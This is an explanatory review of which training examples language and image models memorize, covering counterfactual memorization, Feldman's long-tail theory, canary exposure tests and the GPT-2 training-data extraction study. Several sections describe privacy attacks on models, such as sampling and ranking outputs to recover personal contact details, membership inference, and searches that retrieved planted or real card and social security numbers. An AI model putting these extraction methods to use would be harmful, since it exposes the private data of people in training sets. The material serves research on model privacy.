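# Which training examples generative models memorize, and why atypical ones are at risk

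## What it means for a model to memorize an example

Generative models produce new text or pictures after training on very large collections of existing ones. A model memorizes a training example when it stores information about that example beyond what it could infer from the other examples. Memorization becomes visible when the model reproduces a piece of its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) obtained one person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number from GPT-2, a language model made by OpenAI. Most training examples are never reproduced this way, and since about 2017 researchers have tried to establish which ones are.

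Research on which examples models memorize has produced two answers that seem incompatible. Models most often reproduce text and pictures that occur many times in the training data, yet theory and privacy tests point to examples that occur once and resemble little else. The answers differ partly because researchers use the word "memorization" differently. In *Memorization in deep learning*, a survey, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found no uniform definition and noted that many papers use the word as a synonym for learning or fitting. Some researchers count reproduced copies, while others compare models trained with and without an example. The same document can score at the top of one scale and near zero on the other.

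### How the models train

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. At each position in the training text, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. This lowers the loss, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines for one token as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

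Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss over a text, which makes the loss easier to interpret. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Low perplexity means that the model predicts the text well.

To generate text, the software picks a next token, appends it and repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same continuation. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The probability of sampling a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. In an example from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), a model that gives each token of a 50-token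 passage a 90% probability produces the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

This procedure doesn't prevent a model from storing the data. As Carlini and colleagues point out in the GPT-2 study, a model that had stored every passage and its continuation would have an excellent training loss. For a long time, people were reassured that large models showed little sign of this on average. GPT-2's loss was only about 10% lower on its training data than on other text. But a few documents can have abnormally low losses without noticeably changing an average over millions, and the personal details came from those few documents.

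Diffusion models, a type of image generator, train on a different task. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes two processes, one that gradually turns data into noise and one that turns noise back into data. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) sets out a version in which the software mixes a random amount of noise into a training picture and has the network predict that noise. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the added noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. The result usually matches no training picture, but sometimes it is nearly identical to one.

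### Three measures of memorization

**Verbatim extraction** means getting a model to output a training example word for word, usually by giving it the preceding text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced what has become the standard test. The tester gives the model the opening of a training passage, often 50 tokens, and lets it continue by greedy decoding. The passage counts as extractable only if the next 50 tokens, roughly 25 words, match the original exactly. The paper's example is a training text containing "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model is given the first four words and continues with that number, the number is extractable.

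A yes-or-no result doesn't show how likely a model is to reproduce an example, so some researchers compute the probability of the exact continuation instead. Cooper and colleagues report that a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* has a probability of about 35% under one version of Meta's Llama 1 model, which means that it should take fewer than three attempts on average to produce it. Some text is easy to continue whether or not the model trained on it, so careful studies also score similar text the model never saw. Exact matching makes little sense for high-resolution images, so Nasr and colleagues count a generated image as extracted when its pixel-by-pixel distance from a training image falls below a set threshold.

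**Counterfactual memorization** is how much better a model does on an example when that example was in its training data than when someone left it out. The idea goes back to Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, who stated it for classifiers, models that attach a label such as "bird" to an input such as a photograph:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ], with h trained on S, − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ], with h trained on S without example i

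Here S is the training data, A is the training procedure, xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ is its label, and h is the trained model. The formula uses probabilities because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different models. Suppose 95 of 100 models trained on all the data label a certain photograph correctly, but only 20 of 100 do so when the photograph is left out of training. The score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. A photograph scores zero if models label it correctly just as often when it is left out.

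Language models have no labels, so Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, replaced the correct label with per-token accuracy, the share of positions at which the model's most probable next token is the real one. Retraining without each document in turn was infeasible with some two million documents, so they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the data. About 100 models trained on each document and about 300 did not. The document's score is the first group's average accuracy on it minus the second group's.

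**Membership inference** means deciding from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. The simplest method guesses "yes" when the model's loss on the example is low. Stronger methods compare that loss with the losses of other models, some trained with the example and some without it.

Counterfactual memorization and membership inference both depend on the difference that one example's presence in the training data makes, so they tend to identify similar examples. Verbatim extraction depends on how probable the text is under the trained model, whatever the cause. Membership inference and extraction can therefore give different results even for the same document. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that a successful membership inference does not necessarily mean the model is more likely to generate the text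 than one would otherwise expect.

Computing requirements have also shaped the evidence. Carlini and colleagues chose extraction partly because counterfactual measures can require training hundreds or thousands of models, which is impractical for large language models. Zhang and colleagues trained models with about 112 million parameters for 60 passes over the data, far more than is usual for large models. When a finding about extraction seems to contradict one about counterfactual memorization, the models studied may differ as much as the measures do.

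### Few copies and unusual content

In this literature, "rare" can refer to either the number of copies of an example or its content. To keep these separate, this report calls an example rare when it occurs few times in the training data, whatever it contains, and atypical when its content is unlike most other training examples, however many copies exist.

A photograph of a common bird from a common angle may occur only once in a dataset. It is rare in that sense, but it isn't atypical, because the dataset contains thousands of similar photographs, and a model could label it correctly without training on it. Feldman calls a group of similar examples a subpopulation. Singletons, which matter most to his theory, are examples that are the only members of their subpopulation in the training data, so they are both rare and atypical. Much of the confusion between rarity and atypicality comes from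 assuming that every example that occurs once is a singleton.

The number of copies depends on what one counts. Carlini and colleagues extracted nine random-looking strings from GPT-2 that each came from a single training document but occurred between 10 and 311 times within it, so some were rare only when counted by document. Counting exact copies also misses near-duplicates, which are copies with small changes. The news collection that Zhang and colleagues used contained automated reports on stock options, which followed the same template with different companies and prices. No two were identical, yet the two printed in the paper both scored about 0.036, close to the bottom of the scale.

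Among the printed examples, the highest scores belong to a bulletin in capital letters (0.65), a page mixing English with Arabic (0.58) and a recipe (0.58). But unusual content doesn't always score high. The models did poorly on the hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, even after training on them, so training on them made little measurable difference.

### Three documents compared

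In this example, which uses invented numbers, a language model trains on a large collection of files. The collection includes a software licence notice that appears word for word in 1,000 files, a news story that appears once, and a random 30-digit serial number that also appears once. For simplicity, each digit is one token, so the extraction test for the serial number covers 30 tokens instead of the usual 50. "Without it" means without the one file in question.

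| Document | Files containing it | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Counterfactual memorization | Verbatim extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence notice | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | about 0 | succeeds |
| News story | 1 | 50% | 30% | 0.20 | fails |
| Serial number | 1 | 60% | 10% | 0.50 | fails |

Suppose 1,000 training files contain the same licence notice, and the model can complete the notice perfectly from its opening. Deleting one file and retraining would not change this, because 999 copies would remain. Each file's counterfactual score is therefore close to zero, even though the model can reproduce the text and would lose that ability if all 1,000 files were deleted. The score measures the effect of a single file, so it doesn't show whether the model can reproduce the text, which is what matters to someone worried about copyright. That ability, in turn, is almost no help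 to someone who wants to know whether one particular file was in the training data.

Real data show the same pattern. GPT-2 reproduced the entire MIT licence, a common software licence, and Carlini and colleagues note that such licences occur thousands of times in its training data. Among the roughly 38,000 documents in the news collection with at least one near-duplicate, Zhang and colleagues found that counterfactual memorization fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). This is expected because each model trained on a random quarter of the documents. If a document has ten near-duplicates, a model that didn't train on the document itself still has about a 94% chance of having trained on at least one of them.

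The news story is an intermediate case. Training on it helps the model predict names and details that no other document supplies, which is why the share of tokens for which its first choice is right rises from 30% to 50%. But greedy decoding reproduces a 50-token passage only if the first choice is right at all 50 positions, so a model that is right at only half of them won't reproduce the passage.

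The serial number has the highest counterfactual score of the three. Before training on it, the model gives each of the 30 correct digits a probability of 10%, no better than chance, so the whole number has a probability of 0.1³⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. If training doubles the probability of every correct digit to 20%, the probability of the whole number rises by a factor of 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, to roughly 10⁻²¹. Greedy decoding still fails to reproduce the number, because at 12 of the 30 positions a wrong digit is still more probable than the right one.

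Sampling can also fail to reveal memorized text. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) calculate that when p is 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of success takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Probabilities this small occur in practice. When they compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors, the probability threshold for counting a passage as memorized was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. They therefore reserve "extractable" for memorized text that someone could obtain within a realistic number of attempts, by sampling or by another decoding method that takes similar computation.

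Even if a model will never print the serial number, someone with a list of candidates can identify it by having the model compute the probability of each one. Candidates that were not in the training data would have probabilities near 10⁻³⁰, while the real number's probability would be a billion times higher.

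## 2017 to 2020: Why accurate classifiers memorize rare examples

By 2017, the best image classifiers fitted nearly all of their training labels, including obviously wrong ones, and still classified new pictures well. This conflicted with what machine-learning courses usually teach, which is that memorization is the opposite of generalization, or doing well on new data. On that view, a classifier that memorizes its training labels has overfitted, meaning that it has adapted to accidents of its training data and will do badly on anything else.

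### Networks that fit random labels

A simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made the mismatch hard to ignore. The researchers took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so a truck might be labeled "frog". Random labels have no pattern to learn, so a network can only get them right by memorizing each one. The researchers then trained a standard network on these labels with the same settings they used for the real ones. They repeated the experiment on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes.

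| Dataset and labels | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | Accuracy of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, real labels | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| ImageNet, real labels | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

The CIFAR-10 network learned every random label, and training took only modestly longer than with real labels. So the network could have memorized the entire dataset, but it still learned general patterns when the labels were real.

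Classical theory explains good performance on new data by limits on what a model can fit. If a family of models is too simple to fit arbitrary labels, then a good fit to the training data is unlikely to be an accident. But a family that simple would have done badly on the random training labels, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out. The other classical explanation is regularization, which discourages a model from fitting every detail, for example by penalizing large parameters. But the CIFAR-10 network generalized without regularization, which only raised its accuracy on new pictures from about 86% to 89%. An ImageNet network with two regularizers still fitted 91% of its random labels.

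Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks again fitted every label, and their accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. The networks learned whatever pattern remained and memorized the labels that didn't fit it.

None of this explains why memorization would be useful. Some theorists have since shown that fitting the training data perfectly does no harm on certain problems. Feldman objects that other algorithms do just as well on those problems without a perfect fit, so harmlessness can't explain why the most accurate classifiers memorize.

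### A model of the long tail

Feldman's 2019 explanation starts from the long tail of rare cases in a dataset. Pictures labelled "bird" include many species, photographed from many angles and in many settings, and most of these combinations are rare. Feldman models such data as N subpopulations. In the simplest version, all members of a subpopulation are identical, so a learning algorithm only has to learn the label of each subpopulation.

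The algorithm isn't given the frequency of each subpopulation. The model draws each frequency at random from a list of possible frequencies, called the prior, and rescales the results to sum to one. It draws the labels separately. In the case that matters for memorization, the algorithm can't predict a subpopulation's label well without an example from that subpopulation. The algorithm receives n labelled examples, and its error is the share of new examples it labels wrongly.

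The theorem puts a price on every singleton that the algorithm fails to fit, which means that the trained model gives the wrong label to that training example:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons not fitted)

The "lowest achievable error" is that of the best possible algorithm with the same information. To see where the bound comes from, note that the model draws frequencies and labels independently, so the labels carry no information about the frequencies. The expected error is then a sum with one term per subpopulation: the probability that the algorithm labels it wrongly, times its expected frequency given how often it appeared in the data. For subpopulations that appeared, the best algorithm makes this term zero by repeating the label it saw. For those that did not appear, it can only guess. An algorithm that gets a singleton wrong therefore adds that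 subpopulation's expected frequency to its error. For a subpopulation seen exactly once, the expected frequency is τ₁. (The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations seen twice, three times and so on.)

τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation and E is the average over the possible frequencies. A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. The denominator is the average of this probability without the factor n, which cancels in the ratio. The numerator has an extra factor of α inside the average, so the ratio is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once.

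### Useful and useless singletons

Suppose n/2 subpopulations each have a frequency of 1/n, and another 50n each have a frequency of 1/(100n). Each kind accounts for half of all examples. The table gives the numbers for 10,000 training examples and leaves out the small effect of rescaling.

| | Commoner kind | Scarcer kind |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subpopulations | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
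| Chance of appearing exactly once | 36.8% | 0.99% |
| Expected number of singletons | about 1,840 | about 4,950 |
| Added error if the algorithm gets all of them wrong | 18.4 points | 0.5 points |

A singleton has about a 27% chance of coming from the more common kind (1,840 out of 6,790). Its expected frequency is therefore 0.27 × 1/n + 0.73 × 1/(100n), which makes τ₁ about 0.28/n. Getting one singleton wrong adds very little to the error, but getting all 6,790 wrong adds about 19 percentage points.

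Almost all of that lost accuracy comes from the more common kind of singleton. An algorithm that could tell the two kinds apart could ignore the 4,950 rarer ones and lose only half a point. But an algorithm can judge a subpopulation's frequency only by how many times it appeared, and both kinds appeared once. It therefore has to memorize both kinds to keep the labels that help.

This is also why the classical approach leads to a poor choice of algorithm here. A guarantee that holds for every possible set of frequencies must cover the case where every singleton is a useless outlier. Feldman shows that an algorithm tuned to such a guarantee would not fit any singletons.

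Feldman's main numerical example uses the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the training examples are singletons. Multiplying τ₁ by the number of singletons gives roughly 8%, the share of new examples that belong to a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in training. If there are ten equally likely classes, a random guess is right a tenth of the time, so an algorithm that doesn't fit its singletons loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Even the best algorithm gets about 15% of new examples wrong in this case, all of them from subpopulations that never appeared in training.

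A long tail does not by itself make memorization useful. In the two-kind example, suppose ten very common subpopulations, each with a frequency of 5%, replaced the commoner kind. Nearly half of the training examples would still be singletons, but they would all come from the scarcer kind, and ignoring them all would lower accuracy by only half a percentage point. Feldman proves this in general: if no subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, failing to fit singletons has a negligible effect on accuracy. Which examples are worth memorizing therefore depends on the size of the dataset. With a million training examples instead of 10,000, each subpopulation of the scarcer kind in the table would have a frequency of exactly 1/n, and its singletons would be worth memorizing.

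### From fitting to memorizing

The theorem is about fitting, and a model can fit a label without memorizing it if the other examples are enough to predict it. By the definition of counterfactual memorization, a model's accuracy on a training example equals its accuracy when trained without that example plus the memorization score. Fitting therefore requires a high score only when the other examples predict the label poorly. With ten equally likely labels, models trained without a singleton get it right 10% of the time, so reaching 95% requires a score of 0.85. If similar subpopulations already let the models get it right 90% of the time, a score of 0.05 is enough.

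The same reasoning covers many mislabelled examples. Suppose labellers replace 10% of a dataset's labels with a random choice among ten classes. A singleton's label is then correct with a probability of 91%, and each of the other nine labels has a probability of 1%. A classifier does best by fitting the given label, even though this means memorizing the 9% that are wrong. In Feldman's extension of the theorem, the added error from not fitting a singleton is proportional to the gap between the probabilities of the most likely label and the runner-up. Here the gap is 0.90, so most of the added error remains.

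Memorizing a wrong label can do harm, however, when the example belongs to a well-populated subpopulation, where hundreds of similar pictures show that the label is wrong. The argument is therefore strongest when labelling errors are few and fall mostly on atypical examples, which Feldman thinks is true of most benchmark datasets. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) lists a low error rate among the theory's assumptions.

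Limits on memorization reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Feldman calculates the effect of capping every example's memorization score at 0.5 in a problem with ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow the Zipf distribution. The cap reduces accuracy by at least 1.5 percentage points with 50,000 training examples, and by at least 3.5 with 10,000. If a dataset combines two groups of these sizes, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy. Regularization and model compression can limit memorization in this way. Differential privacy does too, which is one reason it reduces accuracy.

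### Tests on photographs

No one can observe the prior in Feldman's model, so the theory can't be checked directly. But it predicts that real networks will memorize many atypical examples, and that many of those examples will each improve accuracy on a few similar test examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested both predictions in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*.

Feldman and Zhang estimated memorization scores by training many networks, each on a random 70% of the data. They trained 4,000 networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 4,000 for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet. About 2,800 networks trained on any given CIFAR-100 picture, and about 1,200 did not. The later study of counterfactual memorization in language models also trained many networks on random subsets.

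The same networks also show how training on one picture affects accuracy on another. A training picture's influence on a test picture is the share of networks trained with the first that classify the second correctly, minus the share among networks trained without it. A picture's memorization score is its influence on itself.

About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered accuracy on the test pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by about 2.6. Removing memorized pictures also lowered accuracy more than random removal on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet gap looks small partly because the random selection would include about a third of the memorized pictures.

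Removing the memorized pictures shows that they are useful, but not that memorizing their labels makes them useful. An unusual picture might also teach a network general features that help it classify many other pictures. The influence scores come closer to testing the theory. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a training picture had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on a test picture of the same class.

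| Dataset | Pairs found | Test pictures affected | Affected by only one training picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

In CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nearly nine in ten of the affected test pictures depended on a single training picture, as expected if those training pictures were singletons. MNIST had very few pairs, which also fits the theory, because handwritten digits vary little and the dataset has many examples of each.

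They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training pictures in these pairs. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test pictures in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, accounting for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. If the removed pictures had mainly taught general features, accuracy would have fallen across more of the test set.

This evidence is weakened by the many near-duplicates in CIFAR-100, some of which are split between the training and test sets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so part of the benefit comes from how the dataset was assembled. However, more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and the pictures in those pairs looked very similar but mostly came from different series.

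The other weakness is that the experiment found no benefit from most of the memorization. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 training pictures scored above 0.25, and at most 1,015 of them belonged to one of the pairs. This is compatible with the theory, which predicts that networks will also memorize outliers and wrong labels, and a test set of 10,000 pictures probably has no match for many useful training pictures. But the experiment can't distinguish useless pictures from ones whose benefit it couldn't detect, so the influence scores neither confirm nor rule out the theory's explanation for the remaining 17,000 or so.

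The measurements were fairly stable. Feldman and Zhang ran the search twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 networks each time. They found 1,095 pairs in one run and 1,062 in the other, and about 82% of the pairs in each set also appeared in the other. Networks with different designs memorized similar pictures. A method that needed less computation, which retrained only the last layer of a network that had already been trained on all the data, found 38 memorized pictures instead of 18,099. Feldman and Zhang concluded that most of the memorization happens in the earlier layers.

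### Tests on text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on text. They used three tasks: deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and sorting questions and answers by topic (Yahoo! Answers). Their classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text.

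They used a single trained model to estimate how much the probability of an example's correct label would fall if the example counted slightly less in training. This takes much less computation than training thousands of models, but it only approximates leaving the example out. They checked the method on CIFAR-10, where removing the pictures with the largest estimated drops again did more damage than removing random ones.

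All three text tasks showed the same pattern. On the film reviews, removing the 30% of training sentences with the highest scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for removing 30% at random. The test set has only 1,821 sentences, so the difference is about 13 more misclassified sentences, averaged over five training runs.

Zheng and Jiang also measured how atypical the memorized sentences were, whereas Feldman and Zhang had judged atypicality by eye. The film-review data has labels for individual phrases as well as whole sentences, and a typical negative sentence contains few positive phrases. On average, 23% of the phrases in negative sentences were positive, but the share was 36% in the most memorized tenth and 15% in the least memorized tenth. Among positive sentences, the most memorized tenth had a smaller share of positive phrases than the least memorized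 tenth. One of the negative reviews with the highest memorization scores calls its film "a monumental achievement" in inept filmmaking, while the two-word review "A mess" scored zero.

In the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, some high-scoring examples depended on word pairs that rarely occurred together. In one example, the model had to infer that a man playing a keyboard is playing the piano, but "keyboard" and "piano" appeared as a pair only twice in the training data. The study didn't assess which of the Yahoo! questions, which are long, were atypical, so only the removal result supports the theory for that task.

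### How far the argument reaches

One objection comes from a 2017 experiment by Devansh Arpit and colleagues, who found that some kinds of regularization make a network worse at fitting random labels without much reducing its accuracy on real ones. They concluded that learning doesn't require memorization. Feldman replies that nearly all of those regularized networks fitted their real training labels almost perfectly but got at most 78% of new pictures right, so they were still memorizing many of the real labels.

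To apply the theorem to photographs, Feldman also assumes that a model's prediction on one member of a subpopulation tends to match its predictions on the rest. In the theorem's simplest version, new examples can be identical to training examples, but two real photographs almost never match pixel for pixel. Without the assumption, an accurate classifier could be altered to give wrong answers on its exact training photographs and nowhere else. It would then fit none of its training data, and its accuracy on new photographs would be unchanged. The weaker the link between predictions, the less accuracy a model loses by not fitting an example. The link provably holds for some simple algorithms, including ones that copy the label of the most similar training example. Feldman argues by analogy that it also holds for deep networks. The pairs that Feldman and Zhang found are more direct evidence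 that the link exists in practice, at least for some pictures.

*Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) studies a more concrete version of Feldman's theory, in which each subpopulation is a cloud of points. A linear classifier, which can only separate classes with a flat boundary, can't get its error below a certain level, while a nonlinear one with enough capacity to memorize can. The difference in error shrinks as the tail gets shorter, as Feldman's theory predicts.

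The theory also assumes that subpopulations reveal little about each other, so memorizing an example helps only within its own subpopulation. This may understate the value of memorization. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add up the numbers shown in three small pictures. They then tested the networks on new combinations containing two handwritten characters that had each appeared exactly once in the training data. Networks that had memorized the training data often got these sums right if they processed each picture separately before combining the results. Networks that strong regularization had kept from memorizing did much worse. The task is artificial, but it shows how memorizing a fact seen once can help with combinations that never occurred in training.

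Memorization can also interfere with learning. *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, by Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, describes networks that rely on a shortcut and memorize the exceptions. If nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, a network can use the grass to recognize cows and memorize the few that stand on a beach. Its training loss is then almost zero, so training no longer pushes it to learn what a cow looks like. This is consistent with Feldman's theorem, which says that the most accurate algorithms must memorize when the tail is long enough and the labels are hard to guess, but not that every algorithm that memorizes is accurate.

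The theorem's main limitation for generative models is that it concerns only labels. Choosing one of ten labels takes at most 3.3 bits of information, while a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. A network can store the fact that a strange picture shows a frog without storing enough to redraw it. Later work, such as *Trade-offs in Data Memorization* (2025), addresses whether accurate learning can also require a model to store whole examples.

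## 2018 to 2023: Repetition proves the strongest predictor of word-for-word recall

A language model can memorize whole passages instead of labels, including parts that don't help it predict anything else, such as a credit card number in one person's email. Starting in 2018, researchers tested whether language models store such text and which passages they reproduce word for word. A small model could memorize a random number planted once in its training data. Larger models mostly reproduced text that occurred many times, and the number of copies had the clearest effect of any passage property these studies measured. The models were much smaller than current ones, so their scores don't describe today's systems.

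### Planted secrets

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 MB of financial news. They trained a language model with about 600,000 parameters on this text and stopped when its loss on held-out text was lowest. When they gave the model the sentence up to "078-", greedy decoding produced the rest of the number.

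An artificial sequence like this is a canary. Low perplexity alone doesn't show that a model has memorized it, so the researchers drew each canary at random from a large set of sequences in the same format. After training, they ranked the sequences in the set by their probability under the model. A random canary has no reason to rank near the top unless the model memorized it. The canary's **exposure** puts this rank on a logarithmic scale:

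exposure = log₂(number of possible sequences) − log₂(rank of the canary)

One canary was "The random number is 281265017". It ranked first among the 10⁹ possible nine-digit numbers, so its exposure was log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 30, the highest possible value. Exposure falls by one point each time the rank doubles, so it would have been about 20 at rank 1,000 and 1 halfway down the list. The model gave the second-place number, which differed from the canary by one digit, about a fifteenth of the canary's probability. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which tests models after additional training on specific tasks, still uses this formula. It notes that exposure depends on the set of candidates, so a score of 20 means different things for a nine-digit number and a three-word phrase.

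High exposure doesn't mean that a model will print the canary by itself. The most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the canary began with 2. But a search that always extended the most probable partial sequences found a fully memorized nine-digit canary in about 100,000 queries, instead of the billion needed to try every number. Across many models, this search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (The estimates can exceed the true maximum because the researchers usually fitted a curve to a sample of sequences instead of ranking all of them.)

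The experiments also showed that memorization can begin before overfitting. When the model trained on a tenth of the news collection with one canary added, exposure reached 3 after a single pass, which put the canary in the top eighth of the list. After three passes it reached 8, the top 256th. The researchers then used only a twentieth of the collection, so that the model would soon overfit. Its loss on new text fell until the tenth pass and then rose. Exposure peaked at the same point, so the model memorized the canary while it was still getting better at predicting new text.

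This explains why two standard regularizers had no measurable effect on exposure, even when they reduced overfitting. Differential privacy kept exposure below 4, compared with 31 for the ordinary model, but raised the loss on new text by at least about 8%.

Canaries are atypical by design, and one copy was enough in these experiments. But the datasets were tiny, and the model trained on them many times. In larger datasets, a single copy had much less effect. The team also tested Smart Compose, a Google system that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and is trained on billions of word sequences. Canaries that occurred once left no sign of memorization. Even 10,000 copies raised exposure only to about 10, far too low for the search to recover the canary.

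Training settings also affected memorization. The team trained another model twice, with different settings each time. The two versions were almost equally accurate but memorized very different amounts. In one of them, nine copies of a canary were enough for extraction.

To check that artificial canaries weren't misleading, the researchers trained models on Enron's internal emails, which a US regulator had published. They trained each model on one employee's emails. The emails contained ten credit card and social security numbers, and the search recovered three. The other seven had exposures between 10 and 36, so someone with access to the model would have needed far fewer guesses to find them than someone without it.

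### What GPT-2 reproduced

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues searched GPT-2 for memorized text that nobody had planted in its training data. Because OpenAI never released the 40 GB of web pages it had used to train the model, they generated a large amount of text, tried to predict which parts GPT-2 had memorized, and checked the most promising ones.

They generated three sets of 200,000 samples, each 256 tokens long. For one set, the model started without a prompt. For another, they made unlikely tokens more probable during the first 20 tokens to vary the samples more. They started each sample in the third set with 5 to 10 tokens from other web pages.

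They then ranked each set in six ways. The simplest ranking put the samples with the lowest perplexity first, but this favoured repetitive text, such as "I love you" many times over. Most of the other rankings compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of predictability, such as the perplexity of a smaller version of GPT-2 or the sample's size after compression with zlib, a standard program that shortens repetitive text. A sample was likely to be memorized if it had low perplexity under GPT-2 but compressed poorly with zlib.

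The researchers ranked three sets of samples in six ways and took 100 samples from the top 1,000 of each of the 18 resulting lists. They searched the web for exact matches to these 1,800 candidates, and OpenAI then checked the candidates against the training data. This confirmed 604 distinct memorized passages. The best list used samples prompted with web-page openings and the zlib ranking, and 67 of its 100 candidates were memorized. Ranking unprompted samples by perplexity alone found only 9.

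News made up the largest group, with 109 passages, followed by log files and error reports, with 79. Another 54 were licences, terms of use and copyright notices, and 35 contained random-looking strings. Contact details appeared in 32 passages, half of them belonging to private individuals.

Each ranking favoured certain kinds of text, so these numbers don't measure what GPT-2 memorized overall. The zlib ranking often found widely copied passages but only one random-looking string, while comparisons with two smaller GPT-2 models found 13 and 10. The researchers checked only 1,800 of 600,000 samples, so the total number of memorized passages was probably much higher than 604.

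GPT-2 had trained many times on even the nine random-looking strings that each appeared in only one document. OpenAI had removed duplicate pages from the data, but not repeated text within a page. The least frequent of the nine strings occurred 10 times in its document, and GPT-2 trained for about 12 passes over the data, so it trained on that string about 120 times.

Another page with internal repetition allowed a more controlled comparison. It contained links to Reddit discussions, all in the same format, and some appeared far more often than others. The researchers gave three sizes of GPT-2 the beginning that all the links shared and generated 10,000 continuations from each model. Of the 13 links listed in the paper, the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced all ten that occurred at least 33 times and none of the three that occurred 8 or 17 times. The 345-million-parameter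 model produced four, and the 117-million-parameter model produced none. The links had similar content and came from the same page, so differences in content are unlikely to explain the pattern. The figure of 33 comes from one page and one set of models, so it is not a general threshold.

### Removing duplicates from the training data

If repetition causes models to reproduce text, removing duplicates should make them reproduce less of it. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, using C4, a collection of about 360 million web documents. C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but many duplicates remained, including a 61-word sentence about wedding design that occurred 61,036 times.

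To find exact duplicates, Lee and colleagues joined all the documents into one long sequence and built a suffix array, which lists the text from each position to the end of the sequence in alphabetical order. For the word "banana", the list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". The second and third entries both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word. Sorting places repeated passages next to each other, so a program can find them all in one pass without comparing every pair of documents. The researchers deleted repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. About 7% of the tokens in C4 were part of such a passage.

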